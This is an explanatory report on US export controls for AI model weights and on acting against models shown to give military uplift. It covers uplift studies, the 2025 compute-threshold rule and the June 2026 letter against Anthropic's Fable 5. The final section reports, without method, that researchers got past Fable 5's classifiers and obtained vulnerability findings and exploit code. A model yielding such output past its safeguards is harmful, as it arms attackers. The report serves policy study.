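# Export controls on AI model weights as a way to act on findings of military uplift

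## How export control works and what a finding of military uplift is

Export controls are laws that let a government ban, or require a license for, sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons. The United States has long applied them to weapons, machine tools, encryption and computer chips. Since 2025 it has also tried to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) models. A rule of January 2025 covered the files that contain the most advanced models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026 through a second rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign person could use two of its models. Both attempts bear on whether export control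 is a sound way to restrict a model shown to give real help with military work.

### Weights and access

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes them in a footnote as numerical parameters that give the results of some operations more influence than others. Training sets these numbers at great expense. The weights can then be stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model or train it further without the developer's involvement.

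Some developers don't release their models' weights. Customers use these closed-weight models through hosted access, sending requests to a server that the developer or a cloud company runs. The model runs on that server and sends back its answers, so the weights stay there. Many customers connect through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests. The developer can keep a record of requests, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone.

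Other developers post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. It also stresses that users can get past the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a further, usually short, round of training) or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it).

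A restriction can target sending closed model weights abroad, posting weights for public download, or a foreigner's use of a hosted model. Lawmakers designed export control for things that cross borders, and only the first of these indisputably fits that design.

### Measuring uplift

Military uplift is the increase in a person's or state's ability to carry out military tasks when they use a model, compared with what they could do without it. A model that drafts excellent supply plans may give no uplift to a staff that already drafts equally good ones. A finding of military uplift is a documented judgment, based on tests or intelligence, that a given model provides uplift.

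Researchers who test for uplift use the method of drug trials. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such tests. The paper defines a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to an AI system changes human performance on a task, relative to a control group. In nearly all the studies discussed, researchers randomly assigned participants to groups so that differences in skill would tend to cancel out.

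In a hypothetical study, an evaluator recruits 300 junior logistics officers and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. Each officer has four hours to plan the resupply of a brigade over a damaged road network. Senior officers then mark each plan workable or unworkable without knowing which group it came from.

| Group | Tools its members may use | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Internet search and ordinary planning software | 30 of 100 |
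| Open-weight model | The same, plus a model anyone can download | 48 of 100 |
| New model | The same as the search group, plus the new closed-weight model | 54 of 100 |

Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Compared with search alone, the new model adds 54 − 30 = 24 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. This figure measures how much AI helps with the task. But a foreign army can already download the open-weight model, and compared with that model the new one adds 54 − 48 = 6 points, with a margin of about 14, so the data are compatible with no gain. This second figure estimates how much a foreign army would lose if it could not have the new model.

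Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control, which is the comparison group inside a study, from the baseline, which is the reference point for judging the size of an effect. Their interviewees wanted researchers to state both and match them to the decision at hand. Baselines also shift as free models improve, which makes the gain from each new model harder to detect. One interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the baseline hide a large change in what people can do.

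Other difficulties can bias the result in either direction. The officers in the example stand in for foreign staff whom evaluators cannot recruit and whose training and motives differ. A complete novice may show little uplift because he or she does not know how to use the tool; one of Paskov's interviewees, who works at an AI company, suggested that the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Evaluators also have to narrow the task to make a study possible, so a null result for road resupply does not cover resupply by air. The developer may also change the model during the study. Another interviewee described a hosted model that began to refuse requests it had earlier accepted, with no way to get the older version back.

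A model that seems knowledgeable may not provide uplift. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a trial by the research group Active Site in which 153 people spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that represent part of the work of making a virus. Some had the leading models of the time, with safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models are now well over a year old.

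The public evidence is thinner for conventional military work. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, of which six dealt with biology, and the other fields they name are software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. The closest thing to a military measurement comes from a US Air Force exercise in Las Vegas in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams brought software that generates "courses of action", meaning sequences of moves for problems such as re-basing aircraft or routing a bomber with its supporting forces. People working by hand took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the options from the best software were viable.

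Those numbers compare machines with people, whereas an uplift study would compare people who have the machine with people who lack it. The comparison may also overstate the software's advantage because, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Air Force training does not typically cover scenarios of this kind. The teams also brought tools meant for this job, so the results are weak evidence of how much a general-purpose commercial model would help a foreign staff.

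Some military tests of AI concern law and ethics rather than ability. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. A model that scores badly may be unfit for an American headquarters, but the score does not show whether the model would make an adversary's headquarters more capable.

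### Conventional tasks and cyber operations

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a list of military work that includes logistics, intelligence analysis, military medicine, target recognition, missile guidance and network security. Cyber operations need separate treatment because the model's output can itself be part of the attack. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a program and writes code that exploits it, a tester can run the code to see whether it works. A resupply plan has no effect until officers carry it out with trucks and fuel, so the test in the example needs 300 people.

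Cyber skills are also dual-use (they have both civilian and military applications), and the overlap is unusually direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities can help defenders patch them and attackers exploit them. A logistics model is dual-use as well, since supermarket chains and armies both move goods, but its civilian and military users rarely use it against each other.

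In its November 2026 rule, BIS listed more effective "advanced conventional weapons", cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption among the dangers of advanced AI in the wrong hands. But the June 2026 order arose from cyber abilities. It provides no evidence that anyone has yet made a finding of uplift in conventional warfare, and a finding about one kind of task should not be treated as a finding about the other.

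### The two American systems

Two departments control most exports with military value. The State Department controls weapons and military services under the Arms Export Control Act. Its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to everything on the US Munitions List, such as guided missiles. The Commerce Department controls nearly everything else, including dual-use items. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which have been based on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) since 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains that ECRA gives the power to control these exports to the President and directs that Commerce be the main department to exercise it.

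Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items that the State Department controls exclusively are outside the EAR, while almost any other item in the United States, and any item of US origin wherever it is, is "subject to the EAR". This covers even pencils, because it means only that BIS could impose a requirement. A separate provision must actually impose one. AI software that a contractor builds into a missile's guidance system would be a likely candidate for State Department control. Both attempts so far to restrict general-purpose models have gone through Commerce, so most of the relevant terms come from the EAR.

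An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any means. An engineer in Ohio exports a drawing by emailing it to a customer in Toronto or by flying there with it on a laptop. If the customer forwards the drawing to a factory in Brazil, that is a reexport, which is a movement from one foreign country to another of something still subject to US rules. If the customer instead gives the drawing to another firm in Toronto, that is an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

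A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical occasions. If the Ohio engineer walks a visiting colleague from India through the drawings, Commerce treats that as an export to India. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, whereas under the ITAR, every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency counts. This difference matters to any laboratory with an international staff.

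A license is the government's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. A toolmaker that wants to ship a precision lathe to Vietnam may have to tell BIS who will buy it and what for, and BIS can approve, refuse or attach conditions. The Commerce Control List often determines whether the toolmaker needs to apply. Each entry on the list describes a type of item and has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN); 5D002, for instance, covers certain encryption software. Items subject to the EAR that are not on the list, such as office chairs, are labeled EAR99, and an exporter can send most of them to most places without a license. BIS also keeps a temporary series, 0Y521, for items it wants to control while it decides how to classify them.

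An end-use control depends instead on who will use an item and for what, even when the item is not on the list. A pump that a dairy can buy freely needs a license if the seller knows that the buyer makes chemical weapons. Under the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it, exporters now need a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That provision requires no license for the same chips if all the data center's customers are, for example, French.

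Most of these rules apply to everyone, but the government can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a license for specified exports from then on. A maker of chip-making equipment might receive a letter about one Chinese factory while its competitors receive none. The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and semiconductor equipment, that it does not make them public, and that broader public restrictions often follow.

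Under the published exclusion, unclassified technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations, covers library books, open conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". A professor who posts a paper on rocket propulsion to a public website needs no license when a reader in Tehran downloads it. The two exceptions, which remain controlled after publication, are some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame. Open-weight models come close to fitting this exclusion because their developers post weights roughly as the professor posts the paper.

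### From a finding to an effect

None of these instruments begins with a test result. For a finding to reduce danger, six steps must all succeed: someone must make the finding, it must reach an authority, a legal ground must cover it, the authority must issue an order, the company must be able to comply, and the harm must fall as a result. The invented logistics model can illustrate these steps.

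To make the finding, an official has to be able to judge the 24 points as well as obtain them, and developers' reports are often too sparse for that. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that from model cards, the documents that accompany a release, it is "very difficult to know what was actually done", such as whether participants had a day or a week, or took a multiple-choice exam. Security makes the problem worse, because a full account of a dangerous task would help people who want to carry it out.

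An evaluator with a solid result must get it to someone with the power to act, and the arrangements for that have been informal. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an executive order of early June 2026 created a channel for voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. The same article says the concern behind the June 12 letter reached senior officials because another US company contacted them. A commercial rival may pass on a sound warning, but it may also have other reasons to contact officials, and an agency without its own testers would find it hard to tell the difference.

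The official who receives the finding needs a legal ground to act. Export rules attach to an item, a destination, a user or a use, while uplift describes how people perform when they have a model. The Commerce list mostly describes items by technical parameters, and "24 points more workable plans than with internet search" is not a technical parameter. Officials can try to translate the finding into one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the 0Y521 holding series for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters of concern. Alternatively, officials can rely on a power that depends on risk rather than a technical description, such as an is-informed letter, and defend in court their use of it for this finding.

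Officials with a legal ground for export controls are not obliged to use it. The January 2025 rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months, but from May 2025, for the last 18 of those months, the officials responsible for it had instructions not to enforce it. An order therefore depends on political will as well as evidence, and that will can change with the administration.

The company must also be able to comply with the order. If the order on the logistics model forbids the developer to send the weights abroad, it can comply by leaving the file where it is. If the order forbids use by foreign persons, the developer must know every user's nationality. Anthropic did not know this in June 2026, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). When a company can comply only by shutting down a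 model, the order has a much larger effect than its text suggests.

Even perfect compliance may achieve little. If the foreign army in the example can't get the new model, it can use the open-weight one and produce 48 workable plans in 100 instead of 54. The restriction then removes only 6 points, or possibly none, of the 24-point uplift that alarmed the official. If no comparable model had been available for download, the same order would have removed all 24 points. The benefit therefore depends on what other people have released, which neither the order nor the company controls.

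There are four main positions on what the United States should do about AI models that provide military uplift. Some people support a standing license requirement on model weights, because the weights may already have left the country by the time anyone makes a finding and brings it to an official. Others prefer government orders against single models. They think a finding can arrive in time and existing powers can be made to fit it, and they distrust general rules that restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones. A third group would control chips and leave weights unrestricted, because restraining one company does not reduce the harm if people can download a similar model elsewhere. A fourth group wants a release law, which would govern whether a developer may make a model available to anyone at all. They think export law is the wrong legal basis because a model that helps a hostile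 user is dangerous inside the country as well as abroad, and export law can do little when that user is an American at home.

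## The case for a standing license requirement on model weights

Supporters of a standing license requirement argue that the government has to review a transfer of model weights before it happens, because nobody can recall a copy afterward. They also want one rule for all developers.

The fullest version of this argument is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced the rule a week before President Biden left office. Grant, in *Biden's Parting Shot on AI*, reports that Biden gave a speech the same afternoon urging the next administration to "carry forward" his AI policies. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations observed that day that the rule would depend on the Trump administration's support. The administration did not support it, and BIS never enforced it, so the case for the rule rests on its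 reasoning and design.

### Why the license comes before the transfer

BIS argued that the weights are the part of a model an adversary can't easily get on its own. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the arrangement of its mathematical operations) and the supporting code, and outsiders can often reverse-engineer the rest. But a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. A hostile state that has everything else must obtain the weights or train its own, and BIS said training takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. The same rule restricted large exports of chips, so that an adversary who couldn't get the weights would also struggle to produce a substitute.

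BIS also noted that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous tasks, such as helping to develop nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons.

The strongest argument for requiring a license in advance is that weights are easy to copy. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips, and it thought the danger was greater with weights. Unlike a shipment of smuggled chips, a diverted weights file can be copied any number of times and sent anywhere instantly. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains a model's weights and gains "permanent access to the full range of capabilities" of the model.

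This reasoning makes every additional holder of the weights a concern, even a trustworthy one. Suppose, for illustration, that each company storing a copy has a 3% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year. With ten independent holders, the chance that thieves get the weights from at least one of them that year is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. BIS gave no such figures, but it wrote that some risk remains even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It therefore wanted a worldwide license requirement, with exceptions for cases it considered safe.

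BIS also expected the license requirement to delay the spread of model weights. Keeping the newest weights in a few secure places would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections. On this view, the government does not have to show that a model is dangerous before restricting its weights, and testing can happen while the restriction is in force.

Supporters could present the license requirement as a limited burden because the BIS rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil could go on using the most advanced American models through an app or an API. BIS also accepted that American developers might need to store weights abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it aimed to control where the weights went and who held them there.

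### The military risks BIS named

In the rule's preamble, BIS relied on a 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office judged that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful offensive cyber operations, and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance. BIS also cited a Department of Homeland Security report from the same year that reached a similar conclusion about weapons of mass destruction.

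The preamble is more specific about conventional forces when it discusses the chip controls of October 2022. BIS determined then that certain foreign militaries would use advanced AI to improve the speed and accuracy of their decision making, planning and logistics. It also expected them to use AI in autonomous systems, including those for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The invented logistics model clearly falls within these concerns. For weapons of mass destruction, BIS described a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice. For cyber operations, it described AI agents that could carry out advanced attacks.

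BIS was making forecasts about a class of models. It wrote that existing models had "shown concerning capabilities" and that government technical experts agreed the next generation would significantly lower the barriers to threatening activities. It did not support this with a test of any named model, a comparison group or a measured gain. A supporter of the rule can accept that lack of evidence, since a standing requirement is meant to take effect before such evidence exists. But the rule's value then depends on whether the experts identified the right class of models, which BIS defined by the amount of computation used in training.

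### Counting the operations

The rule added a new entry, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The "4" is the list's category for computers, and the "E" stands for technology, as opposed to equipment or software. The entry covered the parameters (the values learned in training) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, such as additions or multiplications.

BIS explained how to count, using a simple network with N weights. In the forward pass, when the model processes a piece of data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 2N. In the backward pass, when the computer works out how to adjust the weights, it does about twice as much work, or 4N. Each piece of training data therefore costs 6N operations, and a training run on D pieces of data costs

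C = 6 × N × D.

For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The formula is only an approximation for a full-sized model, and developers would have had to account for every relevant operation. It is still good enough to show which side of the line most models would fall on:

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Operations (6ND) | Covered by the 10^26 entry? |
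|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | No, but only just |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Later training also counted toward the total. If the developer of the model in the middle row fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^24 operations, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and the weights would come under control. Collecting and selecting the training data did not count.

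A developer might also try to stay under the threshold by having a large model generate training data for a smaller one, which can then pick up some of the larger model's abilities. BIS covered this with a separate provision that applied if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations spent on generating that data to the model's total and, if the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations spent on training that other model.

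Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model took a fifth of its tokens, or 3 trillion, from unpublished output of the model in the bottom row. Writing a token needs only a forward pass, so the larger model used about 2 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^24 operations to write them. The smaller model's total becomes:

- 3.6 × 10^25 for its own training
- 0.6 × 10^25 for writing the data
- 12 × 10^25 for training the model that wrote the data

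The sum is 1.62 × 10^26, above the threshold. If the larger model's weights had been public, the last item would drop out and the total would be only 4.2 × 10^25.

BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. Controlling models below that level would achieve little, because companies around the world already stored the weights of such models and foreign developers offered comparable ones. The government's experts also expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to be more dangerous.

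### Published weights and weaker models

The rule did not cover open-weight models. BIS noted that published information generally falls outside the EAR, but it also defended the exclusion on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in publication, which could let small research groups study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, small companies build products such as translation tools, and governments examine the risks for themselves. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks. A developer could therefore avoid the control by posting its weights online, which both critics and supporters of open models regard as important.

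Companies often train published weights further for their own purposes. The regulation controlled the resulting model only if the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference number, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary of the rule, gives the same limits. Judging by the bottom-row model, 2.5 × 10^25 is about a fifth of the operations needed to train a very large model from scratch, so nearly all ordinary fine-tuning would have stayed outside the control.

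The reference number came from a second exclusion, for closed models that had fallen behind the best open ones. BIS reasoned that a hostile user who can download a better model has no incentive to steal a worse one. The comparison with the open-weight model in the logistics example rests on the same reasoning, but BIS applied it without an uplift study, by the following steps:

1. Identify the most advanced published model.
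2. Measure its ability with a combination of widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance.
3. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
4. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

If the answer at the third step were 3 × 10^26 operations, the closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would become free to export. The allowance for further training of published models would also rise, to 25% of 3 × 10^26, or 7.5 × 10^25. The threshold could thus rise as open models improved, but it could not fall again, because BIS specified that better training methods should not reduce the reference number. A more efficient training method therefore would not bring an exempt model back under control.

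An exporter could apply this exclusion by relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main AI testing body. It could also ask BIS to classify the model. None of these routes required anyone to test the exporter's own model, because the exclusion depended on how the model's training operations compared with the reference number. A developer that used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a disappointing model would still need a license, even if several open models outperformed it. A developer with secret, more efficient methods could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that beat every open model, and that model would be exempt. BIS itself cited such methods as one reason closed models were ahead of open ones.

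### Who needed a license

For models still under control, the rule required a license to export, reexport or transfer the weights anywhere in the world. BIS then removed most of the burden for companies from 19 favored places: the United States, 12 European countries including the United Kingdom, and Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Poland, Israel and India were not on the list. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion of advanced technology and where companies were likely to put the models to good use.

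A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in one of these places could receive weights under a license exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet certain conditions. The exception also covered the company's facilities in other countries, so an American developer could send weights to its own data center in Brazil without applying for a license. It did not cover facilities in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The recipient also had to store the weights securely.

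Companies from everywhere else faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse an application unless the applicant convinced them to approve it. In the preamble, BIS described this presumption as applying to every application for weights, but the regulation applies it only to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the 19 places. The hypothetical cases below all involve an American developer's unpublished weights above the threshold.

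| Proposed transfer | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| To a French company's data center in Lyon | No license if the storage was secure enough |
| To the American developer's own data center in Brazil | No license if the storage was secure enough |
| To a Brazilian company's data center in Brazil | License required, presumption of denial |
| To the Lyon office of a Chinese company | License required, presumption of denial |
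| To the American developer's own data center in China | License required, no exception available |
| To an Indian citizen on the developer's permanent staff in California | No license |

The last row differs from the usual treatment of deemed exports because BIS exempted permanent regular employees of any nationality at companies from the 19 places. Without that exemption, the leading laboratories would have needed licenses for many of their own researchers.

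BIS was also concerned about weights trained in the United States for foreign-owned companies. A Brazilian company could set up an American subsidiary and pay an American cloud provider to train a model for it. The subsidiary could receive the weights in the United States without an export license, then send them to its parent within minutes. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it planned to export the model. If it did, the provider was to apply for a license or tell the customer that it had to. A provider that ignored the warning sign might help the customer break the law.

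### Weights trained abroad

A license requirement limited to American weights would have given developers a reason to train their models elsewhere. BIS therefore extended the control to weights produced abroad with equipment under US jurisdiction. It used a foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made item subject to American export law because of the technology used to make it. Such rules were written for factories, so BIS treated the data center as a "plant" and its advanced chips and servers as the plant's major components.

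Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi trains a model there with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, using advanced chips that are subject to the EAR. The weights have never been in the United States and no American has worked on them. The company would still need a license from BIS to send them to a customer in Egypt, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. Further training on equipment outside US jurisdiction would not remove the license requirement. The company could publish the weights without a license, because the exclusion for published weights applied to foreign models too.

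BIS justified this extension by saying that the danger "applies with equal force" to weights made abroad with American technology. It also considered the extension practical because, it said, training above the threshold required advanced chips, and many foreign developers that were training advanced models or planning to do so used chips made with American technology. The extension depended on the use of this technology, so a model trained entirely on equipment outside US jurisdiction would have escaped it.

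### Conditions for storing weights abroad

The security conditions show that BIS took theft seriously. A data center that held the weights under the license exception had to meet standards consistent with the US government's security requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server room could have no windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet everyone with access and could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

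Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, it could offer only a narrow, well-defined API that specialists had secured against theft of the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 trillion bytes, and six months contain about 15.8 million seconds, so an outflow of about 127,000 bytes per second would be enough. Most home internet connections are faster than that, so almost any useful connection would have come under the API requirement.

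These conditions were to apply later than the rest of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule but 365 days to meet the main security standards. Companies from the favored places could therefore have received weights without a license from May 2025 to January 2026, before they had to meet those standards. The conditions also did not cover weights that stayed in the United States. The argument about irreversible loss supports strict security at home just as strongly, because a thief gets the same model whether he copies it in California or in Lyon, but an export rule was a poor way to require that security.

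### Where a finding would have fit

The conditions for control were the number of training operations, whether the weights had been published, where the recipient was located and headquartered, and how securely it would store the weights. None of these conditions was a test of what the model could do. The exclusion for weaker models did use benchmarks, but they measured the best published model and could only release a closed model from control.

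Suppose evaluators find that the logistics model lets officers produce 24 more workable plans in 100. If the developer had trained the model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, it would need no license under this entry before or after the finding. With 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the license requirement would apply from the day training ended, even if the evaluators had found no uplift. The requirement would end only if the developer published the weights, open models improved enough to raise the reference number, or BIS changed the rule.

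An official could have considered a finding when a company applied for a license. BIS wrote in the preamble that reviewers would consider the model's performance, the destination and the security measures. But the binding text on applications for weights mentions only where the end user has its headquarters, and BIS explained the presumption of denial as a way to check that the end user was secure and unlikely to pass the weights on. For companies from the 19 places, there would usually have been no application, so officials would have had no occasion under this rule to stop a transfer from California to Lyon, even after a finding of very large uplift.

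### Why defenders preferred a simple proxy

BIS called training compute, the number of operations used in training, a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and compute. Researchers disagreed about whether it was better to use extra compute for more parameters or more data, but BIS saw general agreement that models of a given architecture perform better when trained with more compute.

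A license requirement based on training compute can also take effect sooner than one based on evaluation results. Developers set a compute budget before training begins, so they know months in advance whether the finished weights will need a license. Evaluators can begin an uplift study only once there is a model to test. If the restriction waited for their results, the developer could lawfully send the weights abroad in the meantime. If a single diverted copy is a permanent loss, a delay of a few weeks may defeat the purpose of the control.

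Companies can also apply the measure themselves. BIS noted that ECRA calls for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". A developer can calculate 6ND from its own records, and two engineers who do so should get nearly the same answer. An uplift result can be much less clear. In the logistics example, the gain over the open-weight model was smaller than its margin of error, so a company could not tell from it whether it needed a license, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving that the company should have known.

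A fixed compute threshold also treats developers equally. The June 2026 order applied to one company's models, after a rival had contacted officials about them. Under a threshold, every company that trains a model with the same amount of compute has the same obligations, and no official has to decide whose model looks threatening. The drawback is that some harmless models need licenses and some dangerous ones don't. How often this happens depends on how well compute tracks capability, which is much disputed.

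Regulators often accept a rough measure when it only decides which cases an official will examine. This rule also used its threshold to help decide the outcome. Once a model crossed it, a Brazilian company faced a presumption of denial and a French one received an exception with storage conditions, so in most cases nobody would have examined what the model could do. A defender can reply that the government could do no better at the time because it had no established test of military uplift to replace the threshold. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might become available and said it would consider them.

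## The case for government orders against single models

A government that doubts whether a compute threshold picks out the right models can wait for evidence about a particular model and restrict only that one. In the United States, existing law lets officials do this with an is-informed letter. The evidence will often come after release, which defenders of a standing license requirement consider too late. Supporters of the letters reply that the delay matters less when users reach the model through a hosted service, because an order can cut off a hostile user the day officials issue it, and the user keeps only the answers already received.

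### What a letter offers that a rule does not

To write a general rule, BIS must describe a class of items precisely enough for every company to know whether the rule applies to it, and the agency often has to invite public comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a letter avoids the delay of rulemaking and imposes a license requirement immediately. The January 2025 rule gave companies 120 days to comply with most of its provisions, while the June 2026 letter took effect on the evening Anthropic received it.

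An is-informed letter also needs fewer approvals than an export license. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended this at a House hearing. He said BIS can send a letter without the formal approval of the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review applications for export licenses. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

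Officials can match a letter to the evidence more closely than they can match a compute threshold. The January 2025 rule would not have covered the hypothetical logistics model if it was trained with less compute than the rule's threshold. With a letter, officials could name that model without restricting a larger one that gave officers no help. When Commerce acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's other models stayed available.

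Secrecy is sometimes useful too, because officials may learn of a danger from classified intelligence or find a flaw that attackers would exploit if they read about it. Officials would have to justify a new rule in public, but they can send a letter privately to one company. If the finding turns out to be wrong, or the developer fixes the problem, they can narrow or end the restriction with a second letter.

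### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two products share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's response when a request looks like harmful cyber work. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

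The government had seen Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

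On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, draws this from several media reports and adds that it isn't publicly known whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the White House asked. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI, but it is also a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power, so rivalry doesn't easily explain the warning.

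Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wanted Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, while Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard of no national security threat before that. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

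Lutnick required a license for any export, reexport or transfer of either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people.

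Is-informed letters usually concern dealings with specific parties, as Just Security notes, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. It also kept the models from some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards, a risk Rozenshtein pointed out three days later.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The finding behind the order concerned cyber operations. According to Anthropic's June 30 account, the Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

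Officials disclosed very little about the finding. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, contained no details of the danger. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. The public knows about the finding mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. On June 12 the company described the results as a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention the exploit code until June 30.

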